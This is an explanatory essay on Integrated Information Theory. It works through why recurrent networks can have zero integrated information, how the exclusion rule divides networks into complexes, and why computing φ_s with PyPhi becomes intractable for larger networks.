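Their simplest case starts with two units that each receive input from both. One is an AND gate, which turns on if both units were on at the previous step, and the other is an OR gate, which turns on if at least one was. If the units are in the same state, they will be in the same state at the next step, and if they differ, they will still differ. A new network can therefore use one unit to record whether the original units agree, and that unit only has to copy its own state at each step. The second unit is an OR gate that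 receives input from itself and the first unit, so influence between the units runs only from the first to the second.

| AND/OR state | Next state | Matching COPY/OR state | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 01 | 01 |

The two networks differ only in which pattern of on and off units represents each state. Hanson and Walker report that Φ is above zero in every state of the AND/OR network and zero in the other network. They do the same with a three-unit network in which each unit compares its inputs. Its Φ is positive in every state for which Φ is defined, and its twin has a Φ of zero. They call the zero-Φ twins philosophical zombies, systems that behave just like conscious ones but have no experience. They conclude that a measure of consciousness should give the same value to any two systems whose state transitions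 match in this way.

The pairs give a clearer comparison than unfolding does, because the twins are equal in size and efficiency. But they do not compare systems with and without loops, because both twins contain units that act on themselves. Both are therefore recurrent in the sense used here, though not strongly connected. Under the 2023 measure, the self-copying unit in the COPY/OR network is a complex on its own, with a φ_s of 1 ibit. According to that version of IIT, the network is not conscious as a whole but still contains a tiny conscious part.

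The difference in the AND/OR case also depends on the 2014 measure. If the AND unit is off, it will stay off whatever the OR unit does, so cutting the input from the OR unit loses nothing. If both units are on, the OR unit will stay on without input from the AND unit. One of these conditions holds in every state the network can enter by itself, so the network's φ_s is zero under the 2023 measure, even though the two units act on each other. Under the 2026 measure, all four of Hanson and Walker's networks have a φ_s of zero because they are deterministic.

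Adding noise does not produce an exact match for the AND/OR pair. The first unit of the twin records whether the original units differ, and the second records the state of the OR unit. If the original units make occasional errors independently of each other, a single error in the OR unit would have to flip both units of the twin at once. IIT's calculation assumes that units vary independently once the present state is fixed, so this twin would not qualify as a two-unit system.

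Hanson and Walker acknowledge that many computations have no feedback-free twin of the same size. Such a twin exists only if one can keep dividing the states into equal halves whose members always move together. For other cases, they cite the Krohn–Rhodes theorem from automata theory, which lets a designer rebuild any finite machine as a chain of simpler ones with influence running one way. But some of the simpler machines may need more than two states. A chain of on/off units that act only on themselves and on later units can repeat only with a period that is a power of two, so never 3. A device made of on/off units therefore needs feedback between them to signal at every third step, unless it runs for a limited time and the designer unfolds it.

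Their proposed rule also faces an objection. In the twin of the three-unit network, one unit reverses its own state at every step and has no connection to the other two, so someone could move it to another building without changing any transition. If consciousness depended only on the pattern of transitions, the original network and this pair of unconnected devices would have to be equally conscious and equally unified. Some functionalists may accept this, but IIT's defenders can reasonably treat it as evidence that the physical connections matter, since they want to explain the unity of experience.

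### Which premise to reject

The second premise needs a time limit, because a feedforward network loses each input after as many steps as it has layers and so can't match a recurrent network that retains one indefinitely. A limited match is enough for the argument, since experiments end. But the feedforward network would have to be enormous. With a new copy of every neuron for each millisecond, matching one hour of brain activity would take 3.6 million copies of the brain. Doerig and colleagues accept that feedforward brains are impractical and answer that the argument also works for small parts, as in the case of the sound implant. Impracticality alone therefore doesn't defeat the premise.

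The unfolding argument depends more on its third and fourth premises. Anyone who opens the two devices can see which one has feedback, and the third premise allows for this. The dispute is about whether that difference could count as evidence about consciousness. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* argues that unfolding establishes only that two systems match at their inputs and outputs, not that they have the same mechanism, because interventions on their internal variables give different results. On this view, the unfolding argument counts against theories based only on input and output, and against theories of causal structure based only on actual activity. IIT relies on interventions, so the same defence could apply to it.

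This reply shows that the two systems differ in a way that could be relevant to a theory. Doerig and colleagues ask for a test of whether the difference matters to consciousness, and the reply does not provide one. They consider the answer that only the device with positive ϕ is conscious and call it circular, since the only reason to believe it is a prior belief in IIT.

The same standard may also rule out theories that Doerig and colleagues want to keep, such as global workspace theory. This theory says that a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. They argue that the standard does not rule it out because a feedforward network can broadcast too. But a large enough table listing a response for every possible sequence of inputs would also match a person's behaviour, without broadcasting anything. If matching behaviour makes claims about feedback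 untestable, it does the same for claims about broadcasting. Only a theory that ties consciousness to the input-output function itself avoids this problem completely. The premises would then exclude most theories of consciousness that refer to internal processes, which suggests that at least one premise is too strict.

Defenders of IIT can also dispute the first premise. Albantakis and colleagues start from experience itself rather than its behavioural, functional or neural correlates. They propose testing the theory on humans, who know their own experience directly, and then extending it to other systems. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun similarly call for a science "beyond functionalism/behaviorism" in the title of their reply. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2021) reject this defence in *First-Person Experience Cannot Rescue Causal Structure Theories from the Unfolding Argument*.

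Extending a theory beyond the cases that support it is normal in science, but here the human evidence fits at least two explanations. Doerig and colleagues also expect waking human brains to have high ϕ, but they think this is because recurrent wiring lets a brain do more with limited space and energy. If they are right, ϕ could be a good indicator of consciousness in people and still be a poor guide to feedforward machines. Studies of sleep or anaesthesia can't show which explanation is right, because every brain in them is recurrent.

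IIT's requirement for feedback is therefore coherent, and the unfolding argument doesn't show that it is false. But the argument does show that the case for the requirement rests on IIT's account of what it takes to exist as one thing, and that a direct behavioural test is unlikely. The weakest point in that case is the step from the unity of experience to influence in both directions between all parts, because the theory did not include this step until 2014.

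None of this settles whether feedback is sufficient for integration. The unfolding argument requires only that some recurrent systems have positive ϕ, so that they can be compared with their feedforward equivalents. Doerig and colleagues also state that ϕ is always positive in recurrent systems, but the argument's four premises don't include this claim. Hanson and Walker describe feedback as necessary but not sufficient in IIT, and their AND/OR network is strongly connected yet has a φ_s of zero under the 2023 measure.

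## How can a system with feedback have no integrated information?

A network with many feedback loops can still have zero integrated information (φ_s). Its loops may not connect to each other, its connections may make no difference in the current state, or its next state may be certain. A wiring diagram shows only whether the loops connect. The other two conditions depend on what the units compute, and a certain next state makes φ_s zero only under the 2026 revision of the measure.

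### Loops that do not join

The ring and the pair with a self-copying neighbour both belong to a family that Tanabe calls noisy permutation networks. In these networks, every unit copies exactly one source and is the source for exactly one unit. All units have the same reliability, η.

This rule puts every unit on a loop. If we follow the connections from any unit, we must eventually reach a unit we have already passed. It has to be the one we started from, because any other would then have two sources. So each network is either one ring or several unconnected rings, where a unit that copies itself counts as a ring of one. Three units can be wired in six ways under this rule.

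| Wiring of three units | Number of wirings | φ_s of all three at η = 0.75 (ibits) |
|---|---|---|
| Three self-copying units | 1 | 0 |
| A pair and a self-copying unit | 3 | 0 |
| One ring | 2 | 0.494 |

The pair has a φ_s of 0.658 ibits when tested alone, so its feedback produces integration, but only within the pair. A cut between the pair and the third unit removes nothing, and greater reliability wouldn't change that.

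The six wirings also transmit the same total amount of information. If all eight starting states are equally likely, the current state of any of these networks gives 0.566 bits of information about its next state. This total is the sum of what the three connections carry, so it doesn't depend on which units they link. Measuring only how well a network's past predicts its future therefore can't show whether the network is one system or three.

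In this family, 1 in n systems is a single ring, so single rings become rare as the number of units, n, grows. There are n! ways to assign n units their sources, and (n – 1)! of them form a single ring, because we can start at one unit and place the others after it in any order.

This result depends on each unit having only one source. If each possible connection between two different units instead exists with probability one half, 28% of three-unit networks and 68% of six-unit networks are strongly connected. Unjoined loops are therefore a less common reason for a φ_s of zero in networks with many connections per unit.

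Two loops can also fail to form one integrated system when there is a connection between them. In the network A⇄B→C⇄D, suppose that A and B copy each other and D copies C, each with a reliability of 0.75. C turns on with probability 0.8 if B and D are both on, 0.5 if only one is on and 0.2 if neither is. When all four units are on, they all stay on with probability 0.3375.

Cutting the connection from B to C lowers that probability to 0.274, a loss of 0.101 ibits on the effect side, so the first pair does affect the second. But a cut that removes only influences from the second pair to the first changes nothing, so φ_s is zero. Strengthening the connection from B to C wouldn't raise it, because the second pair still wouldn't influence the first. If we let A respond to B and D the way C does, the formulas give a φ_s of about 0.183 ibits for the whole network.

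### Connections that make no difference in the current state

Tanabe proves that a single ring has a φ_s above zero whenever its reliability, η, is between 0.5 and 1. Every cut removes at least one of the ring's connections, and each removal lowers a unit's probability of taking its specified state from η to 0.5. The proof relies on each unit copying a single input, which affects the unit in every state. When a unit has several inputs, one of them can have no effect in some states.

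Consider two units, A and B, that both compute "A or B". Each unit turns on if at least one of the two was on at the previous step, and otherwise turns off. Each receives input from itself and the other, so the pair is strongly connected. The following values come from applying the formulas that Albantakis and colleagues published in 2023.

If both units are on, both stay on with certainty. If we cut the connection from A to B and replace A's signal with noise, B still receives its own "on" signal, which is enough to keep it on whatever the noise does. The same is true of A if we cut the connection from B to A. No cut changes the probability of the next state, so the loss on the effect side is zero for every cut, and φ_s is zero.

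On the cause side, three earlier states lead to "both on" (both units on, or either one on alone), and they tie for the highest intrinsic information. Some cuts produce a loss for some of these states, but that can't change the result, because φ_s is the smaller of the cause and effect values, and the effect value is already zero.

If both units are off, both are certain to stay off, but this now depends on their connections. If we cut the connection from A to B by replacing A's signal with noise, B turns on half of the time. The probability that both units stay off falls to 0.5 if we cut one connection and to 0.25 if we cut both.

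| Current state | Specified next state | Its probability intact | One connection cut | Both cut | φ_s, 2023 measure (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | both on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both off | both off | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |

In the "both off" state, cutting one connection loses log₂(1/0.5) = 1 ibit and cutting both loses log₂(1/0.25) = 2 ibits. The cause side gives the same values, because "both off" is the only earlier state that leads to "both off". Dividing each loss by the number of possible connections the cut affects, one or two, gives a ratio of 1 for both cuts, so they tie. Under the 2023 tie rule, φ_s is the larger loss, 2 ibits. Balduzzi and Tononi's 2008 rule used the smaller loss, which would give 1 ibit here. Under either rule, the pair is integrated when both units are off and reducible when both are on.

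No state of the deterministic pair leads to a mixed state, in which one unit is on and the other is off. The pair can enter a mixed state only if something outside puts it there.

The pair is integrated only when its units are inactive because integration depends on whether a different signal would change what the receiving unit does, as with the silent unit in the five-unit network described earlier. When B is off, an "off" signal from A matters because an "on" signal would turn B on, but when B's own signal is already on, an "on" signal from A makes no difference.

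Under the 2026 revision, both states have a φ_s of zero because the pair is deterministic. But the contrast returns if we add noise. Suppose each unit follows the "or" rule with probability 0.75 and does the opposite otherwise. The pair can now enter all four states, and if nothing outside interferes, we can calculate how often it is in each.

| Current state | Share of steps in this state | φ_s, 2023 measure (ibits) | φ_s, 2026 measure (ibits) |
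|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 12.5% | 0.658 | 0.415 |
| One on, one off | 37.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Both on | 50% | 0 | 0 |

In the "both off" state, the 2026 value is lower because of the cap. Given this state, there is a 75% chance that both units were off one step earlier, so differentiation on the cause side is –log₂(0.75), or 0.415 ibits. In the mixed states, the unit that is on doesn't need the other's signal, so cutting that connection loses nothing. The cause side is also zero, because all four earlier states are equally likely to lead to a given mixed state.

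This noisy pair is therefore strongly connected at every step but integrated at only one step in eight on average, even though its wiring and transition probabilities never change. Hanson and Walker's AND/OR network fails to be integrated for a similar reason.

In the "both on" state, A's signal would keep B on if B's connection to itself failed. One might therefore object that the units support each other even when neither currently needs the support. But the IIT calculation never tests for this kind of backup, because a partition cuts only connections between parts and so always leaves a unit's connection to itself intact.

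Albantakis and colleagues argue that information must be relative to the system's current state, because only an outside observer would average over several states. Someone who rejects this argument could average φ_s over the four states, and the noisy pair would then count as integrated. The zero in the "both on" state therefore depends on IIT's state-by-state assessment of existence as well as on the wiring.

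### When the next state is certain

In 2023, Marshall and colleagues described high determinism as a necessary condition for high φ_s. To show its effect, they made one unit of their deterministic four-unit system noisy, so that the unit entered its expected state with probability 0.6. This lowered the system's intrinsic information from 4 to 1.95 ibits.

The revision by Mayner and colleagues reverses that ranking. It limits intrinsic information by differentiation, which is zero if the next state is certain. The deterministic system now has zero intrinsic information, and the noisy version has –log₂(0.6), or 0.737 ibits. Since intrinsic information caps φ_s, the deterministic system can no longer be integrated.

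Tanabe worked out how this affects a ring of any size. For a ring of n units with reliability η, where n is at least 2 and η is between 0.5 and 1, the formula is

φ_s = min{ 2ηⁿ log₂(2η), –n log₂ η }

The first expression is the loss across the minimum partition. All n units take their specified states with probability ηⁿ. Each cut connection lowers one factor in this product from η to 0.5, which adds ηⁿ log₂(2η) to the loss. The minimum partition cuts two connections in both a pair and a larger ring, so the loss is 2ηⁿ log₂(2η).

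The second expression is differentiation, –log₂(ηⁿ). The cap also includes specification, nηⁿ log₂(2η), but the formula omits this term because it is never smaller than the partition loss when there are two or more units.

As reliability increases from 0.5 to 1, the partition loss rises from zero to 2 ibits, while differentiation falls from n ibits to zero. The loss is zero at 0.5 because each unit's next state is pure chance, so the connections have no influence. The two curves cross once, and φ_s is highest where they cross.

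| Units in the ring | Best reliability | Highest φ_s (ibits) | φ_s at η = 0.75 | φ_s at η = 0.95 | φ_s at η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 0.658 | 0.148 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.827 | 0.822 | 0.494 | 0.222 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.937 | 0.943 | 0.066 | 0.740 | 0 |

At a reliability of 0.75, larger rings have a lower φ_s, because many unreliable units are unlikely to take their specified states together. At 0.95, larger rings have a higher φ_s. A pair's next state is nearly certain, but ten units all copy correctly only about 60% of the time, so a ring of ten could still enter other states.

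Tanabe also proves that as rings grow, the best reliability approaches 1, the probability that all units take their specified states approaches one half, and the highest φ_s approaches 1 ibit without reaching it. For a ring of 1,000 units, the best reliability would be about 0.9993. A large ring of almost deterministic units can therefore still be integrated, because the small uncertainties add up.

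A fully deterministic ring has a φ_s of zero at every size, but it isn't divided in any ordinary sense. Cutting it at its minimum partition still loses 2 ibits, and its φ_s was 2 under the 2023 measure. A zero caused by determinism therefore doesn't show a boundary between systems, unlike a zero caused by unconnected loops.

### The case for the revision

Mayner and colleagues say their main reason for the revision is conceptual. A deterministic system has alternatives only from the perspective of an experimenter who intervenes, not from its own, yet the older formula could give such systems high values.

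This argument has a weakness, because specification still compares the probability of the next state with its average over every state the system could start from. For a deterministic system, some of those starting states may also be available only to an experimenter. If IIT can use them to calculate specification, it is not obvious why they must be disregarded when deciding whether the system has alternatives. Mayner and colleagues treat specification and having alternatives as separate requirements, but a reader can accept IIT's emphasis on the system's own perspective without accepting this way of measuring it.

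They also cite research suggesting that brains operate between rigid order and randomness, and they connect having alternatives with a system's ability to make real decisions. Both points fit the revised measure but provide little independent support for it. Operating in this middle range could help a brain learn or process information even if determinism were no obstacle to consciousness.

The revision also means that a small fault can create integration. A deterministic ring of three units has a φ_s of zero, but if each unit makes an error once in 100 steps, φ_s rises to about 0.043 ibits, even though the ring behaves almost the same. A defender of the revision can reply that this value is also very small, so the measure doesn't jump. But IIT treats the difference between zero and a positive value as a difference in whether something exists as one system, and here a rare error makes that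 difference.

Whether a physical device counts as deterministic also depends on the scale at which we describe it. Mayner and colleagues distinguish differentiation from randomness in the smallest parts. Many internal arrangements of a larger unit may count as the same state but lead to different next states. Changes in the background can have a similar effect. The larger unit can then have alternatives even if its parts are nearly deterministic.

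IIT therefore has to compare descriptions of a system at different scales. Mayner and colleagues give an example with two noisy units that each approximate an AND gate. They also treat the pair as one larger unit, which is on only when both smaller units are on. A parameter p sets the noise, and at p = 0 a unit that should stay off is certain to do so, apart from one small built-in exception. The larger unit has a higher φ_s than the pair when p is above 0.096, and the pair has the higher φ_s when p is below that value. A φ_s of zero for a deterministic description thus applies only to that description, and a complete IIT analysis would have to check the others.

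### What a small sample can show

*Intelligence Without Consciousness the Rise of the IIT Zombies* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports a test of 16 networks of three to six units. The eight feedforward networks had a Φ of zero, while six of the eight recurrent networks had a Φ above zero.

| Recurrent networks tested | Number | Strongly connected | Φ above zero | Mean Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
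| Rings | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.232 |
| Connections in both directions between all units | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.430 |

The preprint describes its results as completely consistent with its theory, but its theorem covers only feedforward networks and makes no prediction for the recurrent ones. The 75% figure mostly reflects which networks the test included. It would have been 100% with only the networks that have connections in both directions, and 50% with only the rings.

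Even if the eight networks had been a random sample, six positive results out of eight would give a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 97% for the true share. Three deterministic on/off units alone have 16,777,216 possible transition tables, and φ_s can differ between states of the same network. A percentage has little meaning until someone specifies which networks, states and levels of noise to count.

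A single feedback system with no integration is enough to refute the claim that feedback always produces integration. The two rings with a Φ of zero would refute it if the calculations were sound, but the preprint used a simplified analysis that replaced IIT's 2014 measure of distance with an approximation and examined only selected groups of units. It also doesn't give the two rings' states and transition tables, so readers can't tell whether the zeros come from the networks or from the approximation. The noisy "or" pair is better evidence against the claim because it has only four states and readers can check its φ_s by hand.

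## When does a connected recurrent system split into several complexes?

IIT's exclusion rule can divide a strongly connected network even if every cut loses something. This happens when some part has a higher φ_s than the whole.

### The search for complexes

To apply exclusion, an investigator has to compare every possible set of units. Marshall and colleagues give a recursive procedure:

1. List every set of one or more units. A network of n units has 2ⁿ – 1 of them, so eight units give 255.
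2. Compute φ_s for each set, with all other units as background.
3. Take the set with the highest φ_s as a complex.
4. Discard every other set that shares a unit with it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the remaining sets until none are left.

If several sets tie for the highest φ_s and do not overlap, all of them are complexes. If they overlap, none of them is definite, so the search discards them and continues with the next-highest φ_s.

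*Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, an October 2026 preprint, uses a stricter definition, in which a complex must have a higher φ_s than every set that overlaps it, including sets the search would already have discarded. The two definitions can give different complexes for the same network, as they do for one of the networks below.

### Three networks of four units

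Marshall and colleagues studied fault lines in three four-unit networks that differ only in their connection weights. In all three, the weights into each unit add up to 1, and a unit is more likely to turn on when the weighted sum of its inputs is higher. All units are off, and each stays off with probability 0.953.

- In the symmetric cycle, each unit has a weight of 0.4 to the next unit, 0.3 to the previous one, 0.2 to itself and 0.1 to the unit opposite.
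- In the network of two pairs, the weights are 0.4 within a pair, 0.15 between pairs and 0.3 from each unit to itself.
- In the network with a loose unit, A, B and C have weights of 0.3 to each other and 0.2 to themselves. D has weights of 0.2 to and from each of them and 0.4 to itself.

The three networks have similar intrinsic information (0.63 to 0.71 ibits), so the shares given earlier (48.1%, 21.2% and 10.0%) mainly reflect how much each network loses at its minimum partition.

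These shares describe only whole networks, so they don't show whether a network splits. Marshall and colleagues don't report φ_s for the parts, but applying their formulas gives the following values.

| Network | φ_s of the whole (ibits) | Highest φ_s of any part | Complexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric cycle | 0.339 | 0.058 (two neighbours) | the whole network |
| Two pairs | 0.148 | 0.235 (either pair) | the two pairs |
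| Three units and a loose one | 0.063 | 0.151 (D alone) | D; A, B and C together |

The two pairs tie but don't overlap, so both are complexes. In the network with the loose unit, D has the highest φ_s, so the search selects it first. The three pairs within A, B and C come next, tied at 0.107. Because these pairs overlap, the search discards them and selects A, B and C together, with a φ_s of 0.095. Under the stricter definition, A, B and C would not belong to any complex, because the pairs among them have a higher φ_s than all three together.

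The 2026 cap changes the result for the two pairs. Both units of a pair stay off with probability 0.907, so the pair's differentiation is 0.140 ibits, which is the most its φ_s can be. The whole network still has a φ_s of 0.148, now higher than either pair's, so it becomes the complex. But this depends on another exact tie, between cutting the links between the pairs in one direction and cutting them in both. If the links in one direction were slightly weaker, the φ_s of the whole would fall to about 0.074 and the network would split again. The network with the loose unit stays divided under the cap because D alone has a φ_s of 0.070, while the whole has 0.063.

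### Eight units and three complexes

Marshall and colleagues also searched a network of eight units, A to H, in which every unit has at least a weak connection to every other. A to E form a cluster around a ring of strong connections (weights of 0.45). F has a strong connection to itself (a weight of 0.769). G and H have equally strong connections to each other but are much noisier than the other six units. The weights between these three groups are only 0.033.

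| Complex | φ_s (ibits) |
|---|---|
| F | 0.49 |
| A, B, C, D and E | 0.12 |
| G and H | 0.06 |

The search finds three complexes, although the network is strongly connected and would look like one system from its wiring diagram alone. Each complex still influences the others.

F shows how a single unit can have the highest φ_s. If all units are off, F stays off with probability 0.881, but if F had been on, it would turn off with probability only 0.254. Replacing F's own signal with noise gives the average of the two, 0.568, so the loss is log₂(0.881/0.568), or 0.634 bits. Multiplying this by 0.776, the probability that F was off one step earlier given that it is off now, gives 0.49 ibits. F has one strong connection, to itself, and no weak link to another unit inside the candidate system, so no other cut loses less. The 2026 cap would lower its φ_s to about 0.18, because F is fairly certain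 to stay off. A high φ_s doesn't make F richly conscious in IIT, because a single unit can have only a low Φ.

### Why adding a unit can lower φ_s

A larger set usually has more intrinsic information, but it can also be partitioned in more ways. Marshall and colleagues built up the five-unit cluster one unit at a time, starting with A. Intrinsic information increased at every step, but φ_s stayed low for the first four sets because a partition could cut the inputs to the newest unit without cutting any strong connections. Adding E completed the ring and ruled out such a partition, so φ_s rose sharply. Adding F, G or H to the cluster made such a partition possible again, and φ_s fell.

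Size also lowers φ_s through selectivity, because a larger set has more possible states. In the network of two pairs, cutting the whole at its minimum partition loses 0.485 bits before weighting by selectivity, nearly as much as the 0.507 bits lost by cutting one pair. The weight is the probability, given the current state, that all the units in the set were off one step earlier, which is 0.30 for the whole and 0.46 for a pair. This difference in weight accounts for most of the difference in φ_s between the pair and the whole.

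In October 2023, Albantakis and colleagues computed complexes for several six-unit networks that differ only in their connections. Three tightly coupled pairs with weak links between them form three complexes. A network in which all traffic passes through one unit forms one two-unit complex and four single-unit complexes. In a third network, the whole has a φ_s of 0.15 ibits, but four of its units have 0.27 on their own, so those four are the main complex. They note that an outside observer would see this last network as a highly integrated whole.

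The same study's six-unit ring does not split, because leaving out any unit breaks its only loop, so every smaller set has a φ_s of zero. Exclusion can divide a network only if some smaller set contains its own feedback loop, which may be a single unit's connection to itself. Size alone does not force a split either, if the October 2026 preprint is right. According to its full title, infinitely many systems satisfy exclusion, and their integrated information can be arbitrarily high.

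### Loops that leave a complex and return

Signals from the cerebral cortex travel through deeper structures, such as the basal ganglia and thalamus, and return to the cortex. According to IIT, these structures can form feedback loops with cortical neurons without belonging to the same complex. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, list these loops among the circuits that influence experience without contributing to it directly, and they argue that IIT explains why. Albantakis and colleagues give the reason in terms of φ_s. They say that a cut across such a loop loses much less than a cut across a dense cortical network, but they do not compute an example.

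This can happen in a network of three units, where A and B stand for the cortex and X for a structure outside it. B copies A, and X copies B, each with a reliability of 0.75. A turns on with probability 0.75 if B and X are both on, 0.65 if only B is on, 0.35 if only X is on and 0.25 if neither is. When all three units are on, the 2026 formulas give 0.035 ibits for the whole network and 0.252 for A and B alone. X therefore stays outside the complex, although it is on a loop with both of them and affects what A does next.

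Strengthening X's connection back to the pair doesn't necessarily bring X into the complex. If A gives X and B equal weight, turning on with probability 0.5 when only one of them is on, the whole network has 0.099 ibits, still less than the pair's 0.142. X has only one connection back to the pair, so cutting X's output is still the division that makes the least difference to the network.

The idea that units can affect a complex without joining it goes back to the theory's first models. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) modelled the reticular formation, a brainstem network that regulates wakefulness, as units with widespread connections to a main complex. These units stayed outside the main complex and belonged to a larger complex with a lower Φ. He also modelled the cerebellum as three modules of eight strongly connected units each, and each module was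 a complex with a Φ of 20 bits.

These results illustrate the same principle, but they were calculated with the 2004 measure, not φ_s. The 2004 version also allowed complexes to overlap, so it included the larger complex in the brainstem model, which would not count as a complex under today's exclusion rule.

### How the choice of grain moves the borders

The search also depends on the grain, which is IIT's term for what counts as a unit and how long a time step is. The units of a brain could be neurons, groups of neurons or whole regions, and a time step could last a millisecond or a second. Marshall and colleagues searched at only one grain, so a search across all grains might not find the same three complexes.

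The time step can change a system's borders. In a ring of four copying units, A→B→C→D→A, each unit affects the next over one step, so the ring is one system. Over two steps, A and C affect each other, as do B and D, so an investigator who recorded only every second state would find two unconnected pairs. With a reliability of 0.75 per step, the ring has a φ_s of 0.370 ibits over one step, and each pair has 0.252 ibits over two.

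Under IIT, the correct grain is the one with the highest φ_s, so of these two descriptions the ring would be correct. The correct grain therefore doesn't depend on the investigator's equipment, provided that someone can search every grain. In practice, a measuring device that is too slow or too coarse could show borders that would be wrong under the theory.

Grouping units in space has a similar effect, because a border can run between groups but not through one. Albantakis and colleagues therefore allow a group to serve as a unit only if it has a higher φ_s than any system built from some but not all of its members. Otherwise an investigator could combine unrelated parts and create integration that the parts do not have.

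Tononi expected the brain's Φ to be higher when the units are small columns of neurons than when they are single neurons, and very low when they are whole brain areas. He expected Φ to peak at a time step between tens and hundreds of milliseconds. A tenth of a millisecond would be too short for one half of the brain to affect the other, so Φ would be zero. He based these estimates on how neurons work, not on a search across units and time steps.

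### Is exclusion justified?

*The Problem with Phi* (Cerullo, 2015) repeats philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's objection to the exclusion rule in the 2014 version of IIT. Schwitzgebel considers the rule an ad hoc way to avoid unwelcome results, such as a conscious United States made up of conscious citizens. He also argues that the rule creates a new problem. If a tiny conscious organism became part of someone's brain, and the two together formed a larger conscious entity, the person would immediately stop being conscious as a separate subject.

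In this example, the larger system would replace the smaller one as a complex only if its φ_s were higher. Adding a weakly connected part usually lowers φ_s, so most such parts would remain outside the complex. But a very small advantage would be enough. Under the 2026 measure, a difference of 0.008 ibits determines whether the network of two pairs contains one subject or two.

Cerullo adds that exclusion is untestable, because nobody could know whether they were part of another conscious entity. He accepts that a person has one experience at a time, but he thinks IIT extends this observation too far.

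Albantakis and colleagues defend exclusion in their 2023 account of the theory, though not as a reply to Cerullo. They start from the observation that every experience is definite. Someone looking at a room experiences the whole scene in front of them, but not the wall behind them. They use their principle of maximal existence to decide which set of units corresponds to this experience. They argue that if a set exists as one entity because its φ_s is the highest, overlapping sets with lower values do not exist as entities.

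The argument explains why exclusion uses φ_s and not some other property, so the rule is not entirely ad hoc. But the observation that experience is definite doesn't establish the rule, because two overlapping sets could each have a definite experience without either subject noticing the other. Ruling this out requires the principle of maximal existence, which a critic can reject while accepting the observation.

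Researchers could, however, test the theory's related prediction that the set with the highest φ_s in the brain should match the regions that clinical evidence links to consciousness. A match would support using φ_s to locate a person's experience. It would not show that overlapping sets lack experiences of their own, so Cerullo's point about testing still applies to that part of the rule.

If IIT dropped exclusion and counted every set with a positive φ_s, the eight-unit network would contain 255 overlapping conscious systems, because every unit sends to every other and so every cut of every set loses something. The 2004 rule would allow fewer, because it discards a set when, and only when, a larger set containing it has a higher value. Applied to the 2023 values for the network of two pairs, it gives three complexes: the two pairs and the whole network. Under either alternative, only a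 φ_s of zero could prevent a recurrent network from being conscious as a whole.

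## How is the partition found in larger recurrent networks?

Marshall and colleagues searched an eight-unit network, which contains 255 candidate systems. Each of the 247 candidates with more than one unit needs its own minimum partition. Tanabe listed every distinct cut for candidates of up to eight units and found that the number of cuts to test rises steeply with size.

| Units in the candidate | Distinct cuts |
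|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 4 | 150 |
| 5 | 1,061 |
| 6 | 7,896 |
| 7 | 61,888 |
| 8 | 510,313 |

Each added unit multiplies the number of cuts by roughly seven or eight. Finding every complex in the eight-unit network requires testing about 1.3 million cuts for each of its 256 states. If the number keeps growing eightfold with each unit, a single candidate of 20 units has about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ cuts. A computer that tests a million cuts per second would need about 1,100 years to test them all.

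### PyPhi and its limits

In *PyPhi*, Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2018) described the free Python package of the same name, which is the reference software for these calculations. That version used the 2014 measure, and its running time grows as n × 53ⁿ, where n is the number of units. They put the practical limit at about 10 to 12 units. As an example, they connected noisy majority gates, which tend to follow most of their inputs, in a ring with links in both directions. On 32 processor cores, finding the main complex took about 1 second for three gates, 16 seconds for five and 2.75 hours for seven.

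PyPhi has since been updated to reflect changes in the theory. Tanabe used a development version of PyPhi 2.1 that includes both the 2023 and the 2026 measures. For rings of two to five units, PyPhi's results differed from those of his formula by less than 10⁻¹⁴ ibits. For larger rings, he relied on a proof.

Testing one cut takes less work under the current measure, because φ_s is calculated from a single specified cause and effect, while the 2014 measure requires recomputing the causes and effects of every subset. But the current measure allows many more cuts. The 2014 measure allowed only one-way cuts between two parts, so a system of eight units has at most 256.

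PyPhi also offers a "cut one" approximation, which tests only the cuts that separate a single unit from the rest in one direction. It reduced the time for seven gates from 2.75 hours to about 38 minutes. Under the 2014 measure, the result can't be lower than the true value, because leaving out cuts can only raise the minimum. φ_s has no such guarantee, because its minimum partition is the cut with the lowest ratio, not the smallest loss. In Tanabe's three-unit ring, with a reliability of 0.75, the approximation would give 0.247 ibits, half the true value of 0.494.

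### What connectivity can settle

Proving that a system is reducible is much easier than proving that it is integrated. One cut that causes no loss proves that φ_s is zero, but proving that φ_s is positive requires either checking every cut or a mathematical argument that covers them all.

The test for strong connectivity can find a cut without loss from the wiring alone. It starts at any unit and marks every unit reachable by following the connections forward, then does the same backward from the same unit. If both searches reach every unit, the network is strongly connected. If either search misses a unit, φ_s is zero. Each search crosses each connection at most once, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of units and connections.

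An extension of this test divides a network into strongly connected components, the largest sets in which every unit can reach every other. Every complex lies within one component, so an investigator can search each component separately. If a network of 20 units has four components of five units each, searching them separately reduces the number of candidate systems from 1,048,575 to 124. PyPhi likewise skips any candidate that isn't strongly connected. It relies on the user's wiring diagram, and a missing arrow can make the results wrong. If the user supplies no diagram, PyPhi assumes that every unit may affect every other.

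A network that passes the test can still have a φ_s of zero, as the noisy "or" pair does in most of its states. Its φ_s can also be positive but extremely small. For a ring of 100 copying units, Tanabe's formula gives about 0.981 ibits at a reliability of 0.993 and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ ibits at a reliability of 0.75, even though the wiring is the same.

### Why large noisy networks have a low φ_s

A ring has few connections, but adding more doesn't solve the problem. Cutting a possible connection between on/off units loses at most one bit, and IIT then multiplies the total loss by the probability of the specified state. Suppose that each of n units enters its specified state with a probability of at most p. Then φ_s can't exceed

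pⁿ × n(n – 1)

because n(n – 1) is the number of possible connections between different units. The first factor shrinks much faster than the second grows. With 200 units and p = 0.9, the limit is about 0.00003 ibits, however the units are connected.

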